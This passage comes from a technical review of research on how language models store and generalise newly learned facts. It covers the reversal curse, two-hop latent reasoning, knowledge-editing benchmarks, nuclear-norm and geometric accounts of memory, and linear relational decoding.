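A more direct method is to score a conclusion only when the model gets its premises right. *ImplicitHop* does this for facts stored in the weights, discarding any chain that contains a fact the model gets wrong when tested on it separately. This keeps failures of recall out of the score, but not conclusions the model had already learned, so the method works best with invented facts.

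### Turning a fact round

GPT-4 named Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, did not name her son. The likely reason was that its training data mostly put the famous person first, but nobody outside OpenAI could check. *The Reversal Curse* therefore also describes an experiment with invented celebrities. One set of 30 facts always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another set always put the description first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order. A third set appeared in both orders, to give the model examples of reversible facts.

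GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, then answered questions in new wording. When the order matched training, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time on the first set and the right name 96.7% of the time on the second. In the opposite order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%. It gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set, so there was no sign of partial learning. Changing the size of the model, adding more data and rewriting the facts as questions and answers did not help. Like Gemini 1.5 Flash, the models could reverse a fact in their prompt.

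These results date from 2023, and later work traces much of the problem to the left-to-right training of causal models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. A modified fine-tuning objective raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names kept intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversals. So the curse is better understood as a weakness of left-to-right training on text in one order than as a general inability to use stored facts.

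### Combining two stored facts

"In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question. The model has to recall that Russ is married to Hay, and then that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The question never names Hay, who is the bridge entity.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented pairs of facts like these. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on the two-hop question and its answer to teach the skill. For the other 243, they taught only the separate facts and kept the two-hop question for the test. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step (chain-of-thought). When they had to answer immediately, they scored no better than chance. In the two models whose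 answer probabilities could be measured, the right answers were about as improbable as answers shuffled between questions.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the models failed because the facts were stored in the wrong order. A language model processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so it can look up Hay's birthplace only if that fact is stored in a later layer than Russ's marriage. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should have been near 50%. Even when they forced the right order, by training the marriages into the early layers and the birthplaces into later ones, the models still performed close to chance.

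The result depends heavily on how the training data presents the facts. When both facts appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-hop questions immediately. But the model may have associated Russ directly with Showing, rather than inferring the connection, because the document mentioned Russ, Hay and Showing together.

A later experiment rules out that shortcut. Balesni and colleagues trained a model on invented people whose favourite things were real, such as a woman whose favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and answered about 65% of the questions about the real things, such as who created Scala. If it had always combined the two facts, it would have scored about 65% on the combined questions, but it scored roughly 20%. Language models can therefore combine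 a newly trained fact with an old one without writing out the intermediate steps, but this one did so in less than a third of the cases where it had both facts.

Balesni and colleagues suspected that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce the word "Hay", whereas the second step needs Hay as an input. Zhiyun Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, provides strong evidence for something like this. Shi trained models on false facts about real people, such as a new citizenship, and then asked about the new country's head of state. As a model reads a question, it forms an internal representation of each phrase, which is a long list of numbers. After fine-tuning, the representation of "the country of citizenship of" the person was no closer to the new country than before. Shi then replaced only this representation, using the one the original model forms when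 it reads the new country's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%, which shows that the model could do the second step once it had the right input.

Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls these two representations together. This raised Llama-3-8B's score on the questions about invented people and real things from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real thing. With ordinary fine-tuning, doubling the size of Qwen2.5 from 7 to 14 billion weights raised its score on Shi's main test only from 30% to 38%.

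Shi also found that MQuAKE, a popular benchmark of multi-step questions about changed facts, mostly measures recall rather than inference. Suppose a model is trained on the statement that a certain novelist is now a citizen of Japan. If a question names one of the novelist's books and asks which country its author is a citizen of, the answer is "Japan", a word that training has already made more likely. If the question asks who the head of state of the novelist's country is, the answer never appeared in the training text. In one set of 300 MQuAKE questions, 241 had answers that appeared in the training text. Plain fine-tuning got 81% to 89% of such questions right but only about 30% of the others, so an average over both would make the model look good at inference.

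Chains can have more than two links. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?* (Shah, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RANK, a set of artificial graphs with questions that require following k links, or hops, from one entity to another. Models fine-tuned on simple facts failed completely at questions with more than one hop. Models given the facts in their prompts also did worse as the number of hops and facts grew, so the fact-in-prompt reference is less reliable for longer chains.

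### Following the consequences of a changed fact

New facts often replace old ones, and then other answers have to change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for these further changes after knowledge editing, which means changing one chosen fact in a model. Its main example gives the musician Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

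| Criterion | What the test checks after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is now a sibling of Nicholas |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include that of Nicholas |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Nicholas is also a sibling of Prince under his full name |
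| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother has not changed |

The rules for logical generalisation cover the case of John and Jane, because if a person's mother changes, their siblings should change too.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. A failed edit therefore could not count as a failed inference. But this means each method is scored on a different set of questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the benchmark on 100 edits, of which between 18 and 99 passed the check, depending on the model and method. It warns against comparing the resulting scores directly.

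Three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases, but their scores on logical generalisation varied widely. In GPT-J, ROME, which rewrites a small part of a model's weights, scored 53.8% on random facts and 5.5% on facts about popular subjects, which have more consequences to update. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best overall results, but GPT-3 still scored only 31% on logical generalisation for popular subjects, at least partly because it often declined to answer.

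Progress since then has been uneven. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods, two of them newer than those in Cohen and colleagues' study. The three methods scored 19% to 26% on logical generalisation and zero on compositionality II. Shi's method scored 49% to 63% on compositionality I in three models, compared with about 30% for CaKE, a method that trains on written examples of reasoning.

Knowledge Update Playground is closer to how a model would meet new facts in practice. Li and Goyal invented changes to 1,000 real entities and used GPT-4o to write five news articles about each. They mixed these with real articles for a training set of about 56 million tokens. Direct questions are about the change. Indirect questions do not mention the entity, but a model that has not absorbed the change is likely to mention the entity in its answer. For instance, a model may have learned that the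 clothing chain H&M has left Russia and still recommend its shops to someone in Moscow.

Li and Goyal wrote 60 indirect questions by hand about changes that both of their models had identified correctly in multiple-choice tests. After training, 0.3% to 3.0% of answers reflected the new fact, and 78% to 85% reflected the old one. When the relevant article was in the prompt, 69.6% reflected the new fact and 25.5% the old one.

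The figure of 0.3% to 3.0% probably understates how well the models did. A good answer to the Moscow question could leave H&M out, and the scoring puts answers that reflect neither fact in a separate group, which made up 15% to 22% of the total. The share of answers that repeat the old fact is a fairer measure, and it was still about three times as high after training as with the article in the prompt. Besides inference, these questions test whether the model prefers the new fact to the old one, which is still in its weights, without any reminder that something has changed. Questions about invented people, like those in the two-hop experiments, avoid this complication because the model has no old facts about them.

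### Is the training text too narrow?

Some of these failures may be due more to the training text than to any limit on what a model can learn in its weights. In ordinary writing, people rephrase a fact, state it in reverse and discuss what follows from it, but in many experiments the model sees one kind of sentence over and over.

O'Neill and colleagues found good evidence for this view when they compared training on a fact in two fixed formats with training on 24 varied examples. With the fixed formats, the share of answers that at least stated the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that used it correctly. With the varied examples, the gap was 3 or 4 points. Some of those examples spelled out consequences of the fact, which might have helped the model on the test. But the gap still shrank from 27.4 points to 5.4 when the 24 varied prompts only asked the model to recall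 or paraphrase the fact. Shah and colleagues likewise report that fine-tuned models switched abruptly from memorising to generalising as the training data became more diverse.

Lampinen and colleagues widened the text differently, by having a model read the training documents in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. On the hierarchy of made-up words, fine-tuning on the expanded data often did better than putting the documents in the prompt. This is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence that a model can infer from facts in its weights. If the added text states that abmes include gruds, a question about it tests recall, because the inference was made in the prompt before training.

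Varied wording is also not always enough. Both *The Reversal Curse* and the experiments on Russ and Hay used 30 versions of each fact, and the models still failed. In *The Reversal Curse*, every version of a fact kept the name and description in the same order, and the test reversed that order. For two-hop questions, even examples of reasoning made little difference. On questions whose answers were not in the training text, CaKE scored between 27% and 34% in Shi's three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and plain fine-tuning scored 30%.

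The two groups of results are compatible because they concern different tasks. A question about a Zorvathine vessel names Zorvathine, so the model only has to recall one new fact and apply it, whereas a question about Russ's spouse never names Hay, so the model has to produce that link internally before it can answer. Varied text seems to help a great deal with the first task and much less with the second. Shi's method improved the second by changing the training objective, without any multi-step questions in the training data. Facts in the weights can therefore support this kind of inference, but next-word training on more paraphrases is probably not a reliable way to achieve it.

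## Why does gradient training generalise some relations and store others as separate facts?

Language models usually cannot combine two newly learned facts about a married couple, Russ and Hay, but they can learn which language people in a city speak from four examples per city. In both cases, the training text never states the answer. One important difference is that many people live in Paris, while only Russ is married to Hay. When many entities share values, such as a city and its language, gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to store their facts in a compressed form that also fills in missing ones.

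### Learning a link from four people

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, divided 100 invented people into five groups of 20 and assigned each group a city and a language. The training text gave everyone's city but the language of only four people in each group. The test covered the languages of the other 80 people. For example, if a model has read that Raul lives in Paris, and that four other people live in Paris and speak French, it should infer that Raul speaks French. Huang and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning because the prompt contains none of the facts needed for the inference.

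They repeated the experiment with four invented pairings: cities with wrong languages, birth countries with programming languages, professions with disliked colours, and sports with kinds of music. They fine-tuned five open models on each training set for 100 passes, then ranked the ten possible answers (such as the five cities and five languages) by the model's probability for each. The table shows the average rank of the expected answer, where 0 is the top. Guessing among all ten answers would give an average of 4.5, and guessing among the five of the right type would give 2.0.

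| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

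All five models almost always ranked the real language first, but this is weak evidence that they learned the link from four people, because they very likely already knew that Parisians speak French. The invented pairings are a better test. The average rank was below 2.0 in 17 of the 20 cases, so the models had usually learned something about which answer went with which group. But the results vary a lot, and Qwen did no better than guessing when the languages were wrong. The reported ranks are also somewhat optimistic, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the best test result.

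The effect also appeared with real people. Huang and colleagues took 500 people from PopQA, a set of questions about real entities, and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. The training data included both facts for half the people. The sport paired with a person's birthplace had an average rank between 0.68 for Gemma and 3.30 for Qwen, where 0 is the top rank and guessing among the ten sports would give 4.5.

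### How a one-layer model fills the gap

To explain these results, Huang and colleagues analyse a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only one layer. Each person, relation and answer is a single token. If the model pays equal attention to the person s and the relation r, the score of a possible answer a is

$$\text{score}(a \mid s, r) = W_{a,s} + W_{a,r}$$

Here W is a table with a row for every answer and a column for every person and relation. The column for "speaks" gives languages higher scores than cities, but which language scores highest depends on the person's column. Training on Raul's city makes Paris the highest-scoring answer for where he lives, but it does not directly raise French above Japanese for the language he speaks.

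A real transformer stores W as the product of two matrices, W = W_O W_Vᵀ. The value matrix W_V converts each token into an internal list of numbers, and the output matrix W_O converts that list into scores. Theorists often simplify the analysis by training W directly as one matrix, since both versions can represent the same tables. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups of four, with one person in each group having both facts. Both versions learned the training facts perfectly, but only the version with two matrices generalised, giving the right answers for the other 60 people.

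They trace the difference to what happens after the model gets every training fact right. The error can still fall if the scores grow, so the weights keep growing, and only their relative sizes settle down. Huang and colleagues use an established result about where they settle. Roughly, gradient descent moves towards the relative sizes that separate right answers from wrong ones by a given margin with the smallest sum of squared weights. The two versions have different weights, so they minimise different things:

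- With one matrix, the sum covers the entries of W, and its square root is called the Frobenius norm. Training sets an entry to zero if the training facts do not need it.
- With two matrices, the sum covers the entries of W_O and W_V. Half the smallest sum that can produce a given W is called its nuclear norm. This equals the sum of W's singular values, which measure the sizes of the separate patterns that add up to W. Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so a table that needs few patterns tends to have a small nuclear norm.

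*The following example is an illustration.* Suppose that training covers Alice's city and language but only Raul's city:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

Training fixes three of the entries and leaves x free. For a 2 by 2 matrix, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, so

$$\|W\|_F = \sqrt{3 + x^2}, \qquad \|W\|_* = \sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2\,|x - 1|}$$

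| x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest at x = 0, where the model has learned nothing about Raul's language, while the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, where the table links Raul to French as strongly as it links Alice. At x = 1 their columns are identical, so a single pattern (Paris and French) covers the whole table. Leaving French out of Raul's column would require a second pattern, which would add more to the nuclear norm than the zero entry removes.

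With more people, the gap may fill only partly. Let m_train be the number of people in each group with both facts, and m_test the number with only a city. Let h be the margin by which the right language beats any wrong answer for the people with only a city, on a scale where the margin for training facts is at least 1. For the version with two matrices, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$h \ge \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}}\right\}$$

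In their experiment, m_train was 1 and m_test was 3, so the margin is at least √(1/3), or about 0.58. The small example gives the same figure if two more people join Raul, because the bottom row of the table is then 1, x, x, x, and the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1/√3. If m_train were 4 and m_test were 16, as in the tests on the five language models, the bound would be 0.5. For the version with one matrix, the margin between the right language and a wrong one is exactly zero.

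The right answer comes first whenever the margin is above zero, and the bound on the margin depends only on the ratio of the two groups. In this model, even one person with both facts would therefore be enough to link a city to a language for a hundred others, although the guaranteed margin would be only 0.1. But the bound describes the outcome of very long training and does not specify how many exposures the model needs to get there.

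### The same mechanism produces false inferences

This calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean. If four people in Paris program in Java, the same mechanism leads the model to infer that Raul programs in Java too. Huang and colleagues call this a hallucination, and conclude that valid inferences and hallucinations can come from the same mechanism. Removing the mechanism to prevent the false inferences would therefore also remove the valid ones.

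"Hallucination" is a slightly harsh word for these errors, because every person in the group with both facts in the training data fits the rule, and a reader who knew nothing else would also suspect a link. The models generalised from a biased sample, and the inference fails because where people live does not determine which language they program in. Huang and colleagues measured only how highly the models ranked each answer, so a model that gave Java a modest probability would score as well as one that gave it a probability near 1. The models did better with real languages than with most invented pairings, probably because the real ones matched their original training.

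The mechanism explains only some of the hallucinations that follow fine-tuning. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, accuracy also fell on relations not in the training set. No repeated pairing linked those relations to the new facts, so these errors probably had another cause.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof concerns a much simpler system than a language model, with one layer and linear attention, which omits the softmax that real transformers use to turn attention scores into proportions. The positive result for two matrices assumes that attention is fixed. The groups are all the same size, and each city goes with exactly one language. The proof also excludes some irregular solutions by assumption, and when there are more than two possible answers, Huang and colleagues only conjecture that training reaches the minimum. LoRA also trains a product of two matrices, so it may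 have a similar preference, but it adds that product to existing weights, a case the theorem does not cover.

The theorem also covers only inferences from one property of a person to another property of the same person. To infer that John and Jane are siblings, a model has to compare the mothers of two people. To answer a two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, the way it infers Raul's language, a model would need to have seen other people married to Hay, along with where their spouse was born. No one else is married to Hay, which may be why Balesni and colleagues' models failed.

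Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, suggest a way to supply the missing link. They study a similar small model with trainable attention and prove that when two entities share a property, training can give them nearly identical internal representations. A further property learned for one then transfers to the other. Two-hop questions can work the same way if the training data also contains an identity statement, such as "Hay is Hay", which shows the model the same name as both a question and an answer. Russ and Hay then both lead to the answer "Hay", so their representations become similar and the model can use Hay's birthplace for Russ.

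The order of training also affects whether a model generalises. Suppose a model first learns that Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and then that Alice speaks French. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, it will infer that Raul speaks French. If it learns that Alice speaks French before it learns that she lives in Paris, it can store every fact and still fail to make the inference, because it has already formed separate representations of the two people. The proof partly builds in this result by assuming that only the final layer is trained in the second phase, so the earlier representations cannot change. But Xu and colleagues also report broadly similar behaviour in experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights. This dependence on order could be a serious problem for a stream, where nobody chooses the order of the facts.

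### Storing a rule and its exceptions

Few real rules are free of exceptions. Some people in Paris do not speak French, and a useful model has to remember them without giving up the rule. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, study this problem with rankings. A model learns that A beats B, B beats C and so on, and has to infer that A beats C. It also has to memorise one result that contradicts the ranking. They show that the model's score for item j beating item k has the form

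$$f(j,k) = r_j - r_k + t_{jk}$$

where r is an item's rank and t is a correction for that particular pair, which is zero for pairs that were not in training. A model with only ranks can judge new pairs but cannot store the exception. A model with only corrections is a lookup table that can store any result but infer none. A model with both can in principle do both.

The balance depends on the model's internal features. Cheng and Lippl describe them by a number α, which is 0 if the features represent the two items separately and 1 if they represent each pair as a unit. A simple network with one hidden layer has an α of about 0.15. For a pair that was in training, the prediction is a mixture of the memorised result, with weight m, and the difference in ranks, with weight 1 − m, where

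$$m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 1/c}$$

Here c is large when the weights can change freely and small when a penalty keeps them from growing. With α at 0.15, m is 0.94 if c is 100 but only 0.13 if c is 1. So a strong penalty makes the model apply the rule even to the exceptions it was trained on. Developers often limit changes to the weights to protect a model's older knowledge, which this analysis suggests could make new exceptions harder to store.

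Weakening the penalty only partly solves the problem, because memorising an exception also distorts the ranks of the items around it, which can lead to wrong answers about pairs the model never saw. Cheng and Lippl found that pretrained language models fine-tuned on rankings applied the rule successfully but made systematic mistakes of the kind their theory predicts. The theory covers models that train only a final layer on top of fixed features, so it is a rough guide to fine-tuning all the weights.

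### Geometric memory

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the facts have a lot in common, and a compressed table is the cheapest way to store them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that models also organise facts that follow no general pattern. They distinguish two ways to store a graph. Let Φ(u) be the list of numbers, or vector, that represents node u. The score of v as a neighbour of u is then

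$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^{\top} \Phi(v)$$

In an associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary labels, and W is a lookup table of the links between them. The vectors for John and Jane are unrelated, and W stores each one's link to Sarah separately. In a geometric memory, the links determine where the vectors lie. The vectors for John and Jane are both close to Sarah's, and therefore close to each other, even though no training text mentions John and Jane together.

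Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this with graphs in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. They trained small transformers from scratch on every link, in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also trained the models to name the first node on the path when given the last, then tested them on the remaining paths. Accuracy on the remaining paths reached 100% in some cases, on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. Random guessing would have an accuracy of one divided by the number of paths in the graph.

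A lookup table does not explain this success well. The model would have to look up the previous node as many as ten times, without having trained on any of the intermediate steps. The number of possible sequences of lookups grows exponentially with the length of the path, and training does not reward a nearly correct sequence. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors so that they could not form a geometry, models failed at the task. In the successful models, the vector for the last node on a path was closer to the vector for the first node on that path than to the vectors for the first nodes on other paths. The model could therefore find the answer with one comparison instead of up to ten lookups.

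Transformers also do better on this task when the graph is stored in their weights than when it is given in the prompt. Earlier work showed that they fail at the same kind of problem, even on small graphs, when each prompt contains a new graph. Training on one graph for a long time gives the model a chance to arrange the whole graph, which a prompt does not. For reversed facts, Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite, with models doing better when the facts were in the prompt.

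### Why does the geometry form?

One possible explanation is that the model arranges the nodes because it has to find paths. But a similar geometry appeared when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models only on individual links. They tested three other explanations and rejected those too:

- The model might not have room for a lookup table. In fact, the same small models could store the links associatively when the vectors were frozen.
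- A lookup table might be harder for gradient descent to find. On very small graphs, it formed within two steps, while the geometry took about 100.
- A geometry might be a more compact way to store the graph. For graphs with few links per node, the lookup table is at most about twice as complex, whether they measure bits or the size of the weights.

A partial explanation comes from Node2Vec, an older method that represents each node in a graph as a vector and gives neighbouring nodes similar vectors. A simple version has no intermediate layer in which to store a lookup table, so it has to encode the graph's links in the geometry of its vectors. These vectors follow the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links. An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

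The leading eigenvectors contain information about distant nodes. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. The entries of A² count the two-step routes between each pair of nodes, and the entries of A⁶ count the six-step routes. Each multiplication by A scales an eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 has twice the weight of one with eigenvalue 1 in A, but 64 times the weight in A⁶. A model that keeps mainly the leading eigenvectors of A therefore keeps most of what determines the longer routes, even though it trained only on single links.

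Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not know why a transformer learns a geometry when it could use a lookup table. Even for the simple Node2Vec model, they can only partly explain why training favours the leading patterns when nothing forces it to. They also cannot yet predict how much of a graph a deeper model will store in each way. Node2Vec's geometry is cleaner than the transformer's, and they conjecture that the transformer mixes geometric with associative storage. If so, different training could make its memory more geometric.

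It is unclear how far these results apply to language. The graphs have only one kind of link, but language describes many kinds of relation, and a model cannot work out from closeness alone whether Jane is John's sister or his mother. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) offers one solution for small models. The vector for a person can be a sum of vectors for each of their attributes, such as a city and an occupation, and a later part of the network then picks out the attribute needed to answer the question.

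### Where the two accounts agree and differ

In both accounts, a model can infer an unstated relation because of how it stores the stated ones, without a separate reasoning step. The models in both cases store facts this way even though they have enough space to store the same facts as a lookup table. Both accounts also predict errors, because a representation that places related entities close together can lead the model to infer links that do not exist.

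They disagree about whether the nuclear norm explains the geometry. In Huang and colleagues' task, some entries in the table are missing, and the preference for a small nuclear norm determines how the model fills them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that a model trained on every link in a graph has no missing entries to fill, yet a geometry still forms. (They describe Huang and colleagues' result as being about the key and query matrices, which control attention, when it is about the output and value matrices, but their objection does not depend on this.)

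The objection is strong but not decisive. Training determines which answers should score highest, but not their exact scores. A preference for a small nuclear norm could still influence those scores, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge. Huang and colleagues' account is more complete for facts with many shared values, because it includes a proof and a formula for the margin, but it does not explain why a graph of unrelated links would also develop a geometry.

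Neither account fully explains the failures on two-hop questions. Russ, Hay and Showing form a short path, so a geometric memory should place Russ near Showing and make the answer easy to find. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that training in only one direction may explain some such failures. In their experiments on large graphs, the models needed training on each link in both directions. They also gave their models extra tokens to process before answering, which the language models did not have when they answered immediately.

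The time a geometry takes to form may matter most for small streams. If a pretrained model also builds a lookup table first and a geometry much later, a few exposures could be enough for recall but too few for inference. Rahmati and colleagues use five steps per batch, far fewer than Huang and colleagues' 100 passes. But the figures of two steps and about 100 come from tiny models trained from scratch. A pretrained model already has a geometry for many of the words in a new fact, so it might need far fewer steps to fit a new person into it.

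## What must a model already know for a new relation to generalise?

A pretrained model already represents Paris and Munich as alike in some ways and different in others. If a new relation follows one of these similarities, a few examples may be enough for the model to extend it to cities the training text leaves out. This seems to depend more on how the model stores the older facts than on whether it can recall them.

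### Relations as linear maps

*Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) introduced linear relational embedding, which represents each entity as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying a person's vector by the matrix for "mother" should give a point close to the mother's vector.

For example, in arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9 where counting wraps from 9 back to 0, the digits can sit 36 degrees apart on a circle, so that "+3" is a rotation of 108 degrees. This rotation moves 4 from 144 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7. The program found an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible sums and answered the other 20 correctly.

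For a stated fact with subject a, relation R and object b, training raises the probability

$$P(b \mid R, a) = \frac{e^{-\|Ra - b\|^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|Ra - v_i\|^2}}$$

where the sum covers the vectors of all known entities. The sum is necessary because a program that only reduced the distance between Ra and b could succeed by shrinking every vector to zero.

Paccanaro and Hinton also tested the method on two family trees, which give 112 facts about relations such as mother, nephew and aunt. They left 12 facts out of training, and the program got all 12 right. It could also name both aunts of a boy called Colin when no training fact stated who his aunts were, because the other facts fixed the meaning of "aunt" and everyone's place in the tree. On a real family of 49 people, they found that most errors occurred because the program counted every son of a man's parents as his brother, including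 the man himself. One matrix cannot check that two people are different, which the inference about John and Jane also requires.

Language models do not train this way, but some of their relations turn out to be nearly linear. Hernandez and colleagues showed this in 2024, and Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. They approximate the step from the subject's internal state s to the output state o as

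$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

where W is a matrix, b is a fixed vector and β scales the part that depends on the subject. For the capitals of countries, this formula reproduced the model's own answer 87.5% of the time. For people's fathers, it did so 7.5% of the time. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear approximations also work very well for relations between forms of a word.

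Rohweder and colleagues could partly predict these scores without using the relation. They estimated what the model was likely to produce about each subject after the words "is known for", then checked how highly the model's answer to the actual question ranked in that estimate. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the linear score. So a relation seems to be nearly linear largely when the subject's representation already makes the answer prominent. The father relation still scored 38 percentage points below the prediction. Almost everyone in the data has a different father, so the formula has hundreds of possible answers.

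### From Paris to crab

Mehri and Schütze tested whether linear structure also determines which knowledge a model can build on. They took a relation the model already knew, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", the new relation links Paris to "crab" and Tokyo to "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on the labels of some places and asked it for the labels of others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich.

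The training text never mentions continents or the relabelling rule. It presents the labels as details from a novel in which each place has an animal emblem, so the model does not learn a false fact about the real Paris. Since the labels are random, the model cannot have read the answer for Munich anywhere. It has to use a similarity between the cities that it learned in its original training. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with invented people, by contrast, fine-tuning itself supplied the shared structure. They explain those results by a preference for a small nuclear norm.

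Mehri and Schütze updated all the weights, gave each fact 80 exposures, 20 in each of four wordings, and tested with a fifth wording. Every model learned its training labels perfectly, so failure to learn the examples cannot explain a low score on the held-out places.

Before fine-tuning, they measured how easily a simple classifier, called a linear probe, could read the original answer from the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name. This state, h, is a long list of numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the states of different subjects vary most, and Mehri and Schütze kept the top 16:

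$$z_k = \frac{v_k^{\top}(h - \mu)}{\sigma_k}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 16$$

Here μ is the average state, v_k is the kth direction and σ_k is the spread of the states along it. For each possible answer, the probe computes a weighted sum of these 16 numbers, and it picks the answer with the highest sum. Its score, which they call Pre-linearity, is its accuracy on subjects it was not trained on, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The score does not use the held-out places in the main test.

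*The following example is an illustration.* Suppose that a model describes four towns by two numbers each. The coastal towns are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the inland towns are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). A lookup table can store all four facts, so recall is perfect. But a linear rule that correctly sorts the towns at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) will get the one at (1, 1) wrong. If f is its score for "inland", then

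$$f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(0,0)$$

When f is negative for the known coastal town and positive for the two inland ones, the right-hand side must be positive, so the rule classifies the fourth town as inland. If instead both coastal towns had a first number of 0 and both inland towns had a first number of 1, the simplest rule would use only that number and classify the fourth town correctly. The model could recall the facts equally well in both cases.

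### Active and inert facts

Mehri and Schütze ran the test on 70 relations and eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. The relations included the headquarters of companies, the continents of places and the population bands of towns. Within each model, the correlation between Pre-linearity and accuracy on held-out subjects ranged from 0.87 to 0.92.

Pre-linearity still correlates with generalisation at 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling simultaneously for four simpler explanations of why some relations generalise well: the model recalls them well, they have few possible answers, they have many training examples, or their subjects are common in pretraining text. Pre-linearity therefore accounts for about half to two-thirds of the variation that these controls leave unexplained.

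Recall was a weaker predictor. It correlated with generalisation at 0.63 to 0.74, but at only 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for Pre-linearity. Mehri and Schütze therefore distinguish active facts, which support generalisation beyond their own recall, from inert facts, which a model can recall but cannot generalise from. The same fact could be active for one task and inert for another.

The choice of labels hardly mattered. In the smallest model, replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts or events, gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93.

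The wrong answers also fit this explanation. If a model gives Munich the label "zebra", it has in effect put Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated all 37,571 errors back into the answers they stood for and compared them with the answers predicted by several possible explanations. When more than one explanation predicted an error, they split the credit. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled each model's wrong answers between subjects. The original model's three highest-ranked answers when asked directly accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

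So the fine-tuned models tended to confuse the subjects that the probe confused, even where the original model's direct answers were different. This is useful evidence because it concerns individual subjects, while the correlations compare whole relations. But the probe's top three answers account for less than a quarter of the errors.

### What a correlation leaves open

Mehri and Schütze did not test whether making a relation more or less linear changes how well it generalises. Linear structure might cause generalisation, or both might result from something else, such as how prominent the answer is in the subject's representation.

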